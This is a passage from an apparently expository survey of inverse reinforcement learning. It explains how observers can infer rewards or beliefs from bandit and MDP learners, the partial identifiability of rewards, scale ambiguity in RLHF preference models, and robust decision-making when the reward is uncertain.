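for some fixed C₀, without worrying about which algorithm the agent uses. Arms with more pulls then get smaller gaps, which is usually the right order.

The method doesn't reliably recover the sizes of the gaps. If the true gap is 0.5 and c is 2, an observer who sets C₀ to 1 estimates it as 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. A longer record doesn't help, because n and log T grow together and the estimate stays near 0.35. Guo and colleagues therefore call the method inconsistent, meaning that its error doesn't vanish as T grows. To do better, the observer needs to know how the agent decides when to stop taking an arm.

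### The moment an agent drops an arm

This decision is easiest to see in successive elimination. The agent proceeds in epochs and takes every remaining arm once per epoch. After n epochs, it gives each remaining arm's average reward a margin of error of

C(n) = √(2 log T/n).

If an arm's average is at least 2C(n) below the highest average, the agent drops it for good. Once only one arm remains, the agent plays it in every later round.

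Suppose there are two arms, T is 10,000 and the agent drops one of them after 200 epochs. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so the difference between the two averages must be at least

2 · √(2 × 9.21/200) ≈ 0.607.

After epoch 199, the difference was still below 0.609, because otherwise the agent would already have dropped the arm. One more reward from each arm can change the difference by at most 0.01. The observer therefore knows, without seeing any rewards, that the two averages differed by 0.607 to 0.619.

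The estimated gap is about 0.61, so if the best arm has a mean of 0.9, the dropped arm has a mean of about 0.29. The main source of error is that averages of 200 rewards differ from the true means. The standard error of the difference between the two arms' averages is at most about 0.05, ignoring the small bias introduced because the averages determine when the agent stops.

Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error of this method is at most a constant times

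√(log(E[n]√K)/E[n]),

which matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. An observer who saw every reward and averaged them would have an error of order 1/√E[n], so hiding the rewards costs the observer very little.

However, the observer may be unable to measure small gaps. The agent keeps an arm with gap Δ for about 8 log T/Δ² epochs, which is about 820 epochs for a gap of 0.3 and 7,400 for a gap of 0.1. With two arms, 10,000 rounds allow only 5,000 epochs, so the agent usually keeps an arm whose gap is less than about 0.12. The observer then learns only that the gap is probably no larger than about 0.12.

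For this agent, the formula does depend only on the number of pulls. It is the pull-count estimate with C₀ = 2√2, which follows from the agent's rule. An observer who knows the rule's form but not its constant still learns the gaps up to a common factor. For example, if the agent drops one arm after 200 epochs and another after 800, the first arm's gap is about twice the second's.

### Agents that keep coming back

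Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) agents never permanently stop taking an arm. In each round, they take the arm with the highest total of average reward plus a bonus C(n), where n is now the number of times they have taken that arm. As the agent keeps taking the best arm, that arm's bonus shrinks until another arm has a higher total, and the agent tries that other arm again.

The observer treats the most-taken arm as the best and looks for the last time the agent takes arm a before returning to it. When the agent takes arm a, that arm has the higher total, and when it returns, the best arm does. The two totals must therefore be nearly equal around that time, which gives

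gap ≈ C(pulls of a) − C(pulls of the best arm).

Suppose T = 10,000 and the agent has taken arm a 100 times and the best arm 9,000 times at that point. The bonuses are 0.43 and 0.05, so the gap is about 0.38. Guo and colleagues prove the same error bound as for successive elimination. The harder part of the proof is showing that the agent has by then taken the best arm often enough for its average to be accurate.

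Their simulations also vary how much the agent explores by replacing log T in the bonus with (T^α − 1)/α. Regret then grows at most like T^α. For T = 10,000 and α = 0.25, this replaces 9.2 with 36, so the agent takes suboptimal arms roughly four times as often. With arm means of 1 and 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and between 500 and 5,000 rounds, the mean squared error of the estimate fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the agent's regret. The relationship was the same for α = 0.15 and α = 0.25. In a test with means of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the observer's estimates were least accurate for the arms with the lowest means, which the agent took least often.

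Guo and colleagues then applied the method to battery charging. The arms are charging protocols, and the reward is the number of cycles a battery lasts. They simulated a UCB agent searching for the best protocol, with lifetimes drawn from distributions fitted to laboratory data and physical simulations. Average lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles at high temperatures, but only from 901 to 962 at low temperatures. With 20 protocols, the observer's estimates improved during the search. One protocol had nearly the same average lifetime in both settings, about 970 cycles at high temperatures and 940 at low, but was easier to estimate at low temperatures because it was close to the best protocol there, so the agent kept testing it.

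A second test used measurements of how switching off each of 12,979 fruit-fly genes affects the replication of an influenza virus. Guo and colleagues sampled sets of 100, 200 and 400 genes, always including one particular gene, and found that the error for that gene hardly depended on the set size, K. This agrees with the theorem, in which K appears only inside a logarithm.

In all these tests, the observer knew the agent's algorithm and settings. This assumption is realistic for a log of automated experiments, but less so for a person choosing between restaurants.

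### Arms that share parameters

The lower bound above assumes unrelated arms. If the mean rewards are linear, samples of good arms also give information about bad ones, so an agent can reveal much more without higher regret. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that works in phases of increasing length. At the end of phase ℓ, the agent drops every arm that looks more than 2 · 2^(−ℓ) worse than the best.

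An arm that survives until the last phase L and is then dropped has a gap of at most about 4 · 2^(−L), which is 0.06 for six phases. The observer selects d such arms, where d is the number of unknown parameters, assumes that each has a gap in the middle of this range, and solves for the parameter vector θ by least squares.

This works well only if the selected arms point in different directions, since nearly parallel vectors give nearly the same equation. Guha and colleagues measure this with ω, which is larger when arms with almost the best reward can point further away from the best arm. The error over T rounds is then at most of order T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)). For arms on a sphere, ω is 2 because the reward gap grows with the square of the angle from the best arm, so the rate is T^(−1/4). As ω grows, the rate approaches T^(−1/2), which is the best possible for any observer up to logarithmic factors.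 Ignoring constants, the error after a million rounds is 0.03 at a rate of T^(−1/4) and 0.001 at T^(−1/2).

In simulations with 4,000 arms on a round ball, the observer's error fell faster than the guaranteed rate, at about T^(−0.43) to T^(−0.49). The relative error in θ was 1% with three parameters and 28% with eight. With eight, the agent's own final estimate was off by 114%, but the observer also knew the best arm and its mean. When Guha and colleagues simulated a film recommender using real ratings from MovieLens, the observer's error was 29% with two parameters and 50% with eight, compared with 0.4% and 46% for the recommender itself.

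### Learners in Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the observer can compare an agent's policies before and after an update. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced the problem of inferring rewards from such changes, assuming that the agent's policy improves over time. Its methods build on a model in which the agent computes the long-run value Q(s, a) of each action under its current policy π₁, including a bonus for randomness. The agent then adopts a new policy π₂ that chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

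Taking the logarithm of π₂ and substituting for Q, as for a finished Boltzmann-rational agent, gives

R(s, a) = τ log π₂(a|s) + γτE[D(s′)] + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where D(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π₁ from π₂ in the next state and v is any function of the state. When the agent stops improving, the two policies are the same, D is zero, and this becomes the formula for a finished agent.

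A single update identifies the reward up to potential shaping, provided the observer knows the policies before and after it in every state. Further updates don't remove this ambiguity, because shaping doesn't affect any later policy either. The observer can still use the recovered reward to plan in the same environment, and Jacq and colleagues report that the observer can outperform the agent it learned from.

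Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that many learners, including people, sometimes get worse before they get better. They assume instead that the agent adjusts its policy's parameters in the direction that most increases its expected reward. In a two-armed bandit, suppose the agent takes arm 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and adjusts x. A step with learning rate 0.1 changes x by

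0.1 · p(1 − p) · (f(1) − f(2)).

If p is 0.5 and x rises by 0.015, the difference in mean rewards is 0.015/(0.1 × 0.25) = 0.6. For an MDP whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, each step gives similar linear equations in the weights, and least squares combines them. The solution is unique if any change in the weights would change at least one step.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learning rate. Ramponi and colleagues also treat the case where the observer doesn't know it, by alternately estimating the rates and the reward weights. In that case the observer can't determine the overall scale of the reward, because doubling all the weights and halving all the rates predicts the same steps.

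Ramponi and colleagues argue that learners can also show an observer situations that experts avoid. A driver learning a new circuit makes mistakes in dangerous places that an expert may never go near, and the way the driver corrects those mistakes reveals that the places are bad.

### What the agent believes

In the successive-elimination example, the observer could narrow the difference between the agent's averages to a range of about 0.01, but that difference estimated the true gap with a standard error of up to 0.05. The agent's choices depend on what it has observed, so they are better evidence about its estimates than about the true rewards. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore aim to infer those estimates.

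Their agents choose at random, like Thompson sampling, and Guo and colleagues had left such agents as an open problem. The agent starts with a normal prior for each arm's mean and updates it after each reward. At any time, it believes that arm a has mean μ(a), give or take a standard deviation σ(a). It then takes the arm with probability

q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ)/σ(a)),

where v is a known increasing function, such as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the agent sets κ so that the probabilities add up to 1. An arm gets a high probability if it looks good or, when its mean is below κ, if the agent is still uncertain about it.

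An observer who knows these probabilities can solve for the agent's beliefs:

μ(a) = σ(a) · v⁻¹(q(a)) + κ.

Subtracting one arm's equation from another's removes the unknown κ. The standard deviations are known, because under a normal prior they depend on how many times the agent has pulled each arm and not on the rewards. If the prior variance and noise variance are both 1, σ(a) is 1/√(1 + N), where N is the number of pulls of a.

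Suppose the agent has taken arm 1 twenty-four times and arm 2 eight times, so the standard deviations of its estimates are 1/5 and 1/3. If v is the standard normal distribution function and the agent now takes arm 1 with probability 0.8, then v⁻¹ gives 0.84 for arm 1 and −0.84 for arm 2. The agent therefore estimates the gap as 0.84 × (1/5 + 1/3) ≈ 0.45. The true gap could be larger or smaller, or arm 2 could be better.

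### Why beliefs get harder to read

This inversion becomes unstable when the agent is almost certain to choose one arm, because very different beliefs then lead to almost the same behaviour. In the last example, increasing the probability of arm 1 from 0.8 to 0.805 raises the inferred gap by 0.01, while increasing it from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the gap by 0.13, from 1.24 to 1.37.

The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and a single choice provides little information about them. Petriconi and colleagues mainly consider agents that update their beliefs only after a batch of rounds, so the observer can estimate each arm's probability from its share of the batch. If an arm with a probability of 0.1% isn't chosen in a batch of 500 rounds, the observer estimates its probability as zero and infers an infinite gap.

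They therefore use only rounds in which the agent takes an arm other than its most-taken one and both arms have a probability above some threshold. Larger batches give better estimates but delay the agent's learning. With four arms and 20,000 rounds, their bound implies with 95% confidence that all the estimated probabilities are within 0.094 of the truth for batches of 500, and within 0.043 for batches of 2,000. Their guarantee requires the threshold to be more than twice this error, which is about 0.19 for the smaller batches and 0.09 for the larger ones.

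The experiments used four arms with means of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, noise with variance 1, and 100 simulated runs. Given the exact probabilities and the right v, the observer recovered the agent's beliefs up to rounding error. With batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rounds, a higher threshold made the inversion more stable but left fewer usable rounds.

Petriconi and colleagues also tested agents that don't follow the assumed rule exactly, using 2,000 rounds and a threshold of 0.4. The observer knew each agent's probabilities but used the wrong formula to interpret them. The errors were smallest for Thompson sampling, larger for Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, and largest for Maillard sampling. The average error on usable rounds levelled off as the agents settled, because few new usable rounds appeared.

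Their main error measure continued to fall, but it divides the total error by all the rounds and counts unusable rounds as zero error. Part of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer usable rounds. With a threshold of 0.4, a round counts only if two arms together have at least 80% of the probability, which becomes rare with more arms. Petriconi and colleagues warn against reading the small errors in the eight-arm tests as better inversion.

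An observer who assumes the wrong rule can misjudge the agent's beliefs even when the choice probabilities are moderate. In the two-arm example, a Thompson-sampling agent that takes arm 1 with probability 0.8 believes the gap is 0.33, but the wrong rule gives 0.45. A wrong assumption about the agent's prior matters less over time. When the observer assumed a prior variance for one arm between a quarter and four times the correct value, the errors were largest early and generally shrank as the agent's data outweighed its prior.

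### An observer misled by a stuck learner

When a greedy learner settles on a decoy, its beliefs permanently differ from the true rewards. From then on, it takes the decoy's best arm in every round, as a successful learner would if the decoy were the true reward function. An observer who assumes the learner has succeeded will rule out the true reward function and keep the decoy as a candidate.

In one example, the class is {(2, 1), (0.5, 1)}, where (0.5, 1) is a decoy for (2, 1). A greedy agent starts with one sample of each arm. The observer knows the class and how the agent learns, but sees only the choices the agent makes after those first samples.

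| Choices after the warm-up | Probability if (2, 1) is true | Probability if (0.5, 1) is true |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 in every round | 23% | 77% |
| Arm 1 for a while, then arm 2 forever | 8% | 23% |
| Arm 1 in every round | 69% | 0% |

If the agent always takes arm 2, an observer who assumes it has found the better arm concludes that (0.5, 1) must be the true reward function. An observer who allows that the agent may have settled on the worse arm, and who initially considers both reward functions equally likely, gives (0.5, 1) a probability of 77%. That probability never rises, because once the agent has settled on arm 2, both functions predict the same choices.

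Seeing the agent's later rewards wouldn't help either, because arm 2 has a mean of 1 under both functions. If the observer wants to know what the agent believes, rather than which function is true, the correct answer is (0.5, 1) in both cases.

Several independent learners would reveal more. If (2, 1) is true, the probability that five of them all end up on arm 2 is only about 0.3%. A single learner that stays on arm 1 forever rules out (0.5, 1). Knowing the best arm's mean would also settle the question here, since it is 2 under one function and 1 under the other. But it isn't enough if the arms are unrelated. Guo and colleagues' observer would assign the known best mean to the arm the agent takes most often, which is the wrong arm for a stuck learner.

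Their observer can rely on its demonstrators because they explore. With rewards between 0 and 1, two arms and 10,000 rounds, successive elimination drops the best arm with a probability of at most four in a trillion. The greedy learner in the table fails 31% of the time. An observer who mistook it for a successive-elimination agent might notice the mistake, because dropping arm 1 after a single sample would imply a gap of 8.6, far larger than either function allows.

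The mistake can also sustain itself if the observer acts on it. Chan and colleagues study a robot that sees which arm a person asks for, but not the resulting rewards, and decides which arm they take. If the person knows what they want and only slips occasionally, the robot does well by taking the arm they have asked for most often. This rule can fail if the person is a greedy learner. For a problem with one arm of known value and one of unknown value, Chan and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, the person asks for the known arm and the robot agrees, even though the other arm is better. The person then learns nothing new and asks for the same arm again, and the robot treats each request as more evidence that this arm is the better one.

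A robot that expects the person to be learning can avoid this by occasionally trying every arm, whatever the person asks for, and doing so less often over time. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair's average loss per round then shrinks to zero if the person most often asks for the arm with the best average so far. In the two-arm class, the robot's occasional pulls of arm 1 would bring that arm's average towards 2, and the person would start asking for it.

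## When does the remaining ambiguity matter?

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. In the two-state example, an agent that heads for B 90% of the time may get a reward of 2.20 on arrival in B or 4.39 one step later. Both rewards lead to the same best policy in that environment, so an observer who only wants that policy can use either. But the observer would need to know which reward is right to predict what a more patient agent would do.

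*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) turned this idea into a general test. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended it to observers who have the wrong model of the agent.

### Comparing data with uses

Let D(R) be the data an observer would collect, in unlimited quantity, if R were the true reward. Let U(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The data put two rewards in the same group if D(R₁) = D(R₂), and the use tolerates confusing them if U(R₁) = U(R₂). The data are sufficient for the use if, for every pair of rewards,

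D(R₁) = D(R₂) implies U(R₁) = U(R₂).

Any two rewards that can't be distinguished from the data must be interchangeable for the intended use. Skalse and colleagues write this as D ≤ U and say that D is no more ambiguous than U.

For example, let D be the sales record of the shop that charges everyone $4. The true function A and its rival B are in the same group. The record isn't sufficient if U is the best price, which is $6 under A and $4 under B, but it is sufficient if U is the average takings at $4.

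The relation also compares two data sources. If D₁ ≤ D₂ but not D₂ ≤ D₁, the first source reveals strictly more about the reward. Anything computed from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source itself. An agent computes its choices from the long-run values Q(s, a), so if those values aren't enough for some purpose, the choices can't be enough either.

### From noisy choices to the best policy

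Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which adds another ambiguity that they call S′-redistribution. Suppose a switch works half the time. A reward of 2 when it works and 0 when it fails has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so the agent behaves the same under both. The choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known temperature determine its reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

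Neither change affects how the agent's policies rank in the environment where the observer watched it. Noisy choices are therefore enough to rank all policies. They also determine the scale of the reward, which the ranking does not depend on. If the agent got 4.39 on arrival in B instead of 2.20, it would head there 99% of the time instead of 90%, but the ranking would stay the same.

A full ranking of policies is more than enough to find the best ones. Swapping the shop's mean rewards at $4 and $8 leaves $6 as the best price but changes which price comes second. The ranking also includes policies that mix actions. Charging half the customers $6 and the other half $8 earns 3.70 on average, more than the 3.60 from charging $4. If $4 earned 3.80, it would rank above the mixture, although the order of the three prices would stay the same. So a ranking of all policies determines the ratio of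 the suboptimality gaps.

An agent that acts optimally is at the bottom of this order. Its choices are enough to find a best policy, but Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a bandit with only two arms, those choices don't always determine how the other policies rank. If the agent always picks the same one of several equally good actions, its choices don't even determine the full set of best policies. For example, a shop that earns the same at $4 and $6 but always charges $6 makes the same choice as a shop that would lose money at $4.

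### Comparing courses of action

Instead of watching an agent, one can ask a person which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) they prefer. Skalse and colleagues assume that the person favours the one with the higher total discounted reward, but makes more mistakes when the totals are close. As in a Boltzmann-rational choice, the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to the other are the difference in totals divided by the temperature. The table shows what each kind of data leaves ambiguous, even in unlimited amounts.

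| Data | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories of any length | Rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories from a starting state | Shaping that has the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for transitions the agent can't reach |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same, plus the scale of the reward |
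| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent in every state | Any shaping, and redistribution between next states |
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

Comparisons of any length reveal so much because they include comparisons between a single step and doing nothing. The answers show whether that step's reward is positive, and their frequency shows how large it is. This fixes even the constant that an agent's choices leave undetermined.

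A person who never makes mistakes can reveal less about the reward function than one who sometimes does. Suppose a safe action leads to an outcome worth 3.60, while a risky one leads to 4.20 or 3.20 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it averages 3.70. If the safe outcome were worth 4.00, the safe action would be better, but the order of the three outcomes would be the same. Someone who always ranks single outcomes correctly would therefore give the same answers in both cases. The two cases can be told apart if the person makes mistakes, because they would confuse 4.00 with 4.20 more often than 3.60 with 4.20. Skalse and colleagues caution that this method requires knowing the exact form of the noise and asking about each pair many times.

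Some sources complement each other. Preferences between lotteries rule out redistribution but leave the scale of the reward open, while a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices determine the scale but leave redistribution open. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone. But they found that within a single environment, most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity, so data from several environments may help more.

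### A broken switch

All the positive results above assume that the observer uses the reward in the environment where they learned it. If the agent in the two-state example has zero reward everywhere and γ = 0.5, an observer could equally infer the earlier shaped reward, which gives 0 for staying in A, 0.5 for switching from A, −0.5 for staying in B and −1 for switching from B.

Now the switch in A breaks, so pressing it leaves the agent in A. An agent with the zero reward is still indifferent between its actions, but an agent with the shaped reward receives 0.5 for each press, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, so it presses the switch forever. If it starts in B, it now moves to A, because receiving −1 for the move and then pressing the switch forever is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, while staying in B forever is worth −1.

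The 0.5 was originally offset by a loss that the agent would suffer in B. With the switch broken, the agent gets the 0.5 but never reaches B, so it avoids the loss. This is possible because the reward depends only on the state and action. As Skalse and Abate show, shaping a reward of this form uses the average potential of the next state, so it depends on the transition probabilities. If the reward also depended on the next state, pressing the broken switch would give 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0. Shaping that uses the actual next state preserves the best policies for any transition probabilities.

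But a reward that depends on the next state allows redistribution, which causes failures of its own. Suppose a switch works with probability 50% and the true reward for pressing it is 1. The observer might infer a reward of −549 when it works and 551 when it fails, since the average is also 1. If the switch improves slightly and works 51% of the time, the average under the inferred reward becomes

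0.51 × (−549) + 0.49 × 551 = −10.

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, even slightly, any average reward under the new probabilities is consistent with some reward function that fits the old data. Even noisy comparisons of trajectories provide no information about the rewards for transitions that were impossible when the data were collected.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If we multiply the shaped reward above by 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.5 is still indifferent. At γ = 0.51, staying in B forever is worth −500/0.49, or about −1,020, while leaving for A and staying there is worth −1,000. The agent now strictly prefers to leave, by a margin that depends only on the size of the potential the observer chose.

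To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards. To compute it, they remove shaping and redistribution from each reward, rescale both to the same length, and take half the ordinary distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The shop's functions A and B are about 0.45 apart. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little under the other, relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, while a large distance means the loss can be large.

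For every behaviour that an optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent can show, the compatible rewards provably include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for any change in the transition probabilities. It also holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions do not affect what happens next.

These are worst cases, and knowing more about the reward can exclude them. The improved switch fails only if there are rewards in the hundreds. If the observer knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, changing the probability by one percentage point could change the average by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate also point out that if the true reward is probably simple, and the observer's method favours simple rewards, data that distinguish the simple rewards from each other may be enough.

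### Comparisons without a common scale

Comparisons are also the usual feedback for training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their answers, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

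1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note, only differences between rewards affect these probabilities, so only differences are identifiable.

The comparisons also have to connect the items. If people compare X with Y and Y with Z, adding the two reward differences gives the difference between X and Z. But if they only compare responses to the same prompt, adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to one prompt doesn't change any prediction, so the data can't show whether a good answer to one question is better than a mediocre answer to another. For the same reason, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the comparisons give no information about the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length.

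This ambiguity doesn't affect which response to each prompt is best, but the scale can matter in training. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the original model gives two responses equal probability and the penalty has weight 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the trained model should choose the better one 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards should raise this to 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither figure.

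The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale by assuming that the noise is the same for every response. This means it can express disagreement between people only by shrinking the difference in reward. Two mediocre responses and two controversial ones both produce an even split. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a more flexible model in which people's valuations of each response follow a normal distribution with its own mean r and standard deviation s. The probability of preferring response 1 is then

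Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves this probability unchanged. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% preference for the first response, and so do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2. If the standard deviations are not fixed in advance, then neither the scale of the rewards nor the constant added to them can be determined from preferences.

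Fang and colleagues restore both with two questions about each response on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Each question asks whether the valuation reaches a fixed threshold, c₁ or c₂, with c₁ < c₂. If a share q₁ of the answers to the first question and q₂ of the answers to the second are yes, let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

s = (c₂ − c₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = c₁ + s·z₁.

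Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people say that response A reaches the first threshold and 50% say it reaches the second, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so r is 1 and s is about 1. If the shares for response B are 69% and 50%, then z₁ is about 0.5, so r is still 1 but s is about 2. People value the two responses equally on average but disagree more about B.

The numbers assigned to the thresholds set the zero and the unit, so the anchors supply a common scale by convention. Respondents must also mean the same thing by "acceptable" from one response to the next. Existing data sets seldom include such answers, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models or with language models acting as judges. On four data sets where people's preferences diverge, their method outperformed the alternatives they tested, both in reward modelling and in subsequent RLHF. However,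 the scale in those tests came from the automated judges.

Some comparisons involve several objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets people answer that two options are incomparable, which they tend to do when each is better on a different objective. In its model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the reward differences across objectives and on how much those differences vary. Swapping the rewards for speed and safety changes neither, so the answers can show that the objectives conflict, but not which reward is for speed and which is for safety.

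### When the model of the agent is wrong

So far, the observer has known how the agent's choices depend on its reward. But the observer may assume a rule D when the agent follows a different rule, D′. If the true reward is R₂, the observer sees D′(R₂) and infers some R₁ with D(R₁) = D′(R₂). Skalse and Abate call D robust to this mistake if R₁ and R₂ are always equivalent for the intended use. They also require that D be sufficient for that use if it were correct, and that the agent never do anything D rules out.

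If the observer only wants the best policy, assuming Boltzmann-rationality is fairly safe. Skalse and Abate prove that this assumption is robust exactly when the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. ("Best" here means having the highest ordinary long-run value, without a bonus for randomness.) For example, a shop might charge $6 on 90% of days and pick $4 or $8 with equal probability on the rest. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational shop with τ = 1 infers that $4 and $8 are each worse than $6 by log(90/5) ≈ 2.9. The true gaps are 0.60 and 1.00, so the observer gets both their sizes and their ratio wrong, but still correctly identifies $6 as the best price.

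When the inferred reward is used to rank all policies, the assumption is robust only to a wrong temperature, which just rescales the reward. Any other error in the assumption gives a wrong ranking for at least some rewards.

Assuming that the agent acts optimally is not robust to any error in that assumption. The observer takes the actions they see to be the best ones, so if any of them isn't, the observer infers the wrong optimal policies. The observer can make some mistakes in modelling a Boltzmann-rational agent and still infer the right ones, because that agent's choices contain more information than these uses of the reward require, while optimal actions alone contain no extra information.

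None of these models is robust to even arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities, for the same reasons that transfer fails. Skalse and Abate find this worrying because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to tell afterwards which γ an agent used.

They also show that tiny errors in the observed choices can produce the largest possible error in the inferred reward. In a two-armed bandit with τ = 1, an agent that takes arm 1 on 50.1% of rounds prefers it by 0.004, while an agent that takes arm 1 on 49.9% of rounds prefers arm 2 by 0.004. The two rewards rank the arms in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. The problem remains even if we consider only large rewards, since adding 1,000 to the reward of both arms makes the rewards large without changing the gap.

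This result is less worrying than the one about discount factors. The distance rescales rewards so that all count equally, but if an observer picks the wrong arm here, the agent loses only 0.004 per round. With a wrong discount factor, the absolute loss can also be large.

### Agents whose preferences change with time

People often discount in a way that no value of γ can describe. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps from now has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

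With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person joins, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. With any other kind, the modeler must decide whether the best policy is the one the person prefers at the start or the one they prefer later, and whether the person foresees the change.

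Skalse and Abate prove that the choices of an agent that discounts non-exponentially don't, in general, reveal enough about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy. By contrast, the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent that discounts exponentially always reveal enough to identify the optimal policy in the environment where it acts.

This happens, for example, with a noisy version of the gym-goer who has τ = 1 and correctly foresees their own behaviour. After joining, they exercise with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27%. At the start, joining is therefore worth −1 + 0.27 × (−16/2 + 30/3) ≈ −0.46, so they join 39% of the time. They would behave in exactly the same way if joining had a reward of −0.33, exercising −1 and the benefits 0, because exercising would again be worth −1 after joining, and joining would be worth −0.33 + 0.27 × (−1/2) ≈ −0.46 at the start. But the best plan at the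 start is to join and exercise under the first reward, and to go home under the second.

At the gym, the person's choices reveal only the reward for exercising plus half the reward for the benefits. When they planned at the start, they gave these rewards weights of 1/2 and 1/3, a different proportion. With exponential discounting, the proportion would be the same both times, so the choice at the gym would reveal what the observer needs to know.

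### Choosing well without knowing the reward

Most methods pick one compatible reward and use it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no guarantee about the result. They also object that the test by Skalse and colleagues is hard to apply except in simple cases, and that it gives only a yes or no, so a source counts as insufficient even if using the wrong reward would do very little harm.

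They propose choosing the decision directly. Let L(R, x) be the loss from decision x if R is the true reward. The observer picks the x whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest:

minimise over x the maximum of L(R, x) over all feasible R.

If the true reward is in the set, the true loss can't be higher than the minimum. Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too high, the observer needs more feedback or has to accept the risk.

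Suppose an adviser has seen only the shop's sales at $4 and knows that either A or B is true. Recommending $4 loses 0.60 per customer if A is true, and recommending $6 loses 0.60 if B is true. Charging half the customers $4 and the other half $6 is not the best policy under A or B, but it loses only 0.30 per customer in either case.

Even when the task is to report a reward, the safest answer may be one that the data exclude. In the earlier example of parabolas with a known peak height of 0.8, a mean of 0.79 at arm 0.5 leaves two possible peak positions, 0.4 and 0.6. Reporting 0.5 gives an error of 0.1 in both cases, while reporting 0.4 or 0.6 risks an error of 0.2. But the data rule out a peak at 0.5, which would give that arm a mean of 0.8.

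Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another under an unknown reward. It finds the smallest and largest differences that the feedback allows and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. In their example, a simulated person called Alice values passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Under her true reward, one policy is better than another by 0.39. From one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, Rob-ReL bounded this difference between −0.62 and 1.02 and reported 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary compatible reward could have produced an error of 1.64.

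The estimate was only 0.19 from the truth, but the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't establish which policy Alice prefers. The method gives the best estimate it can despite the ambiguity and reports how much ambiguity remains. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of samples and computing steps the method needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though other tasks would need other algorithms.

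The guarantee also holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward. If Alice discounts hyperbolically and the observer assumes she doesn't, her reward may lie outside the set, and the true error can exceed the stated maximum. Rob-ReL allows for a demonstrator who falls short of the best policy by up to a known amount. A larger allowance makes the set more likely to contain the true reward but also raises the maximum error.

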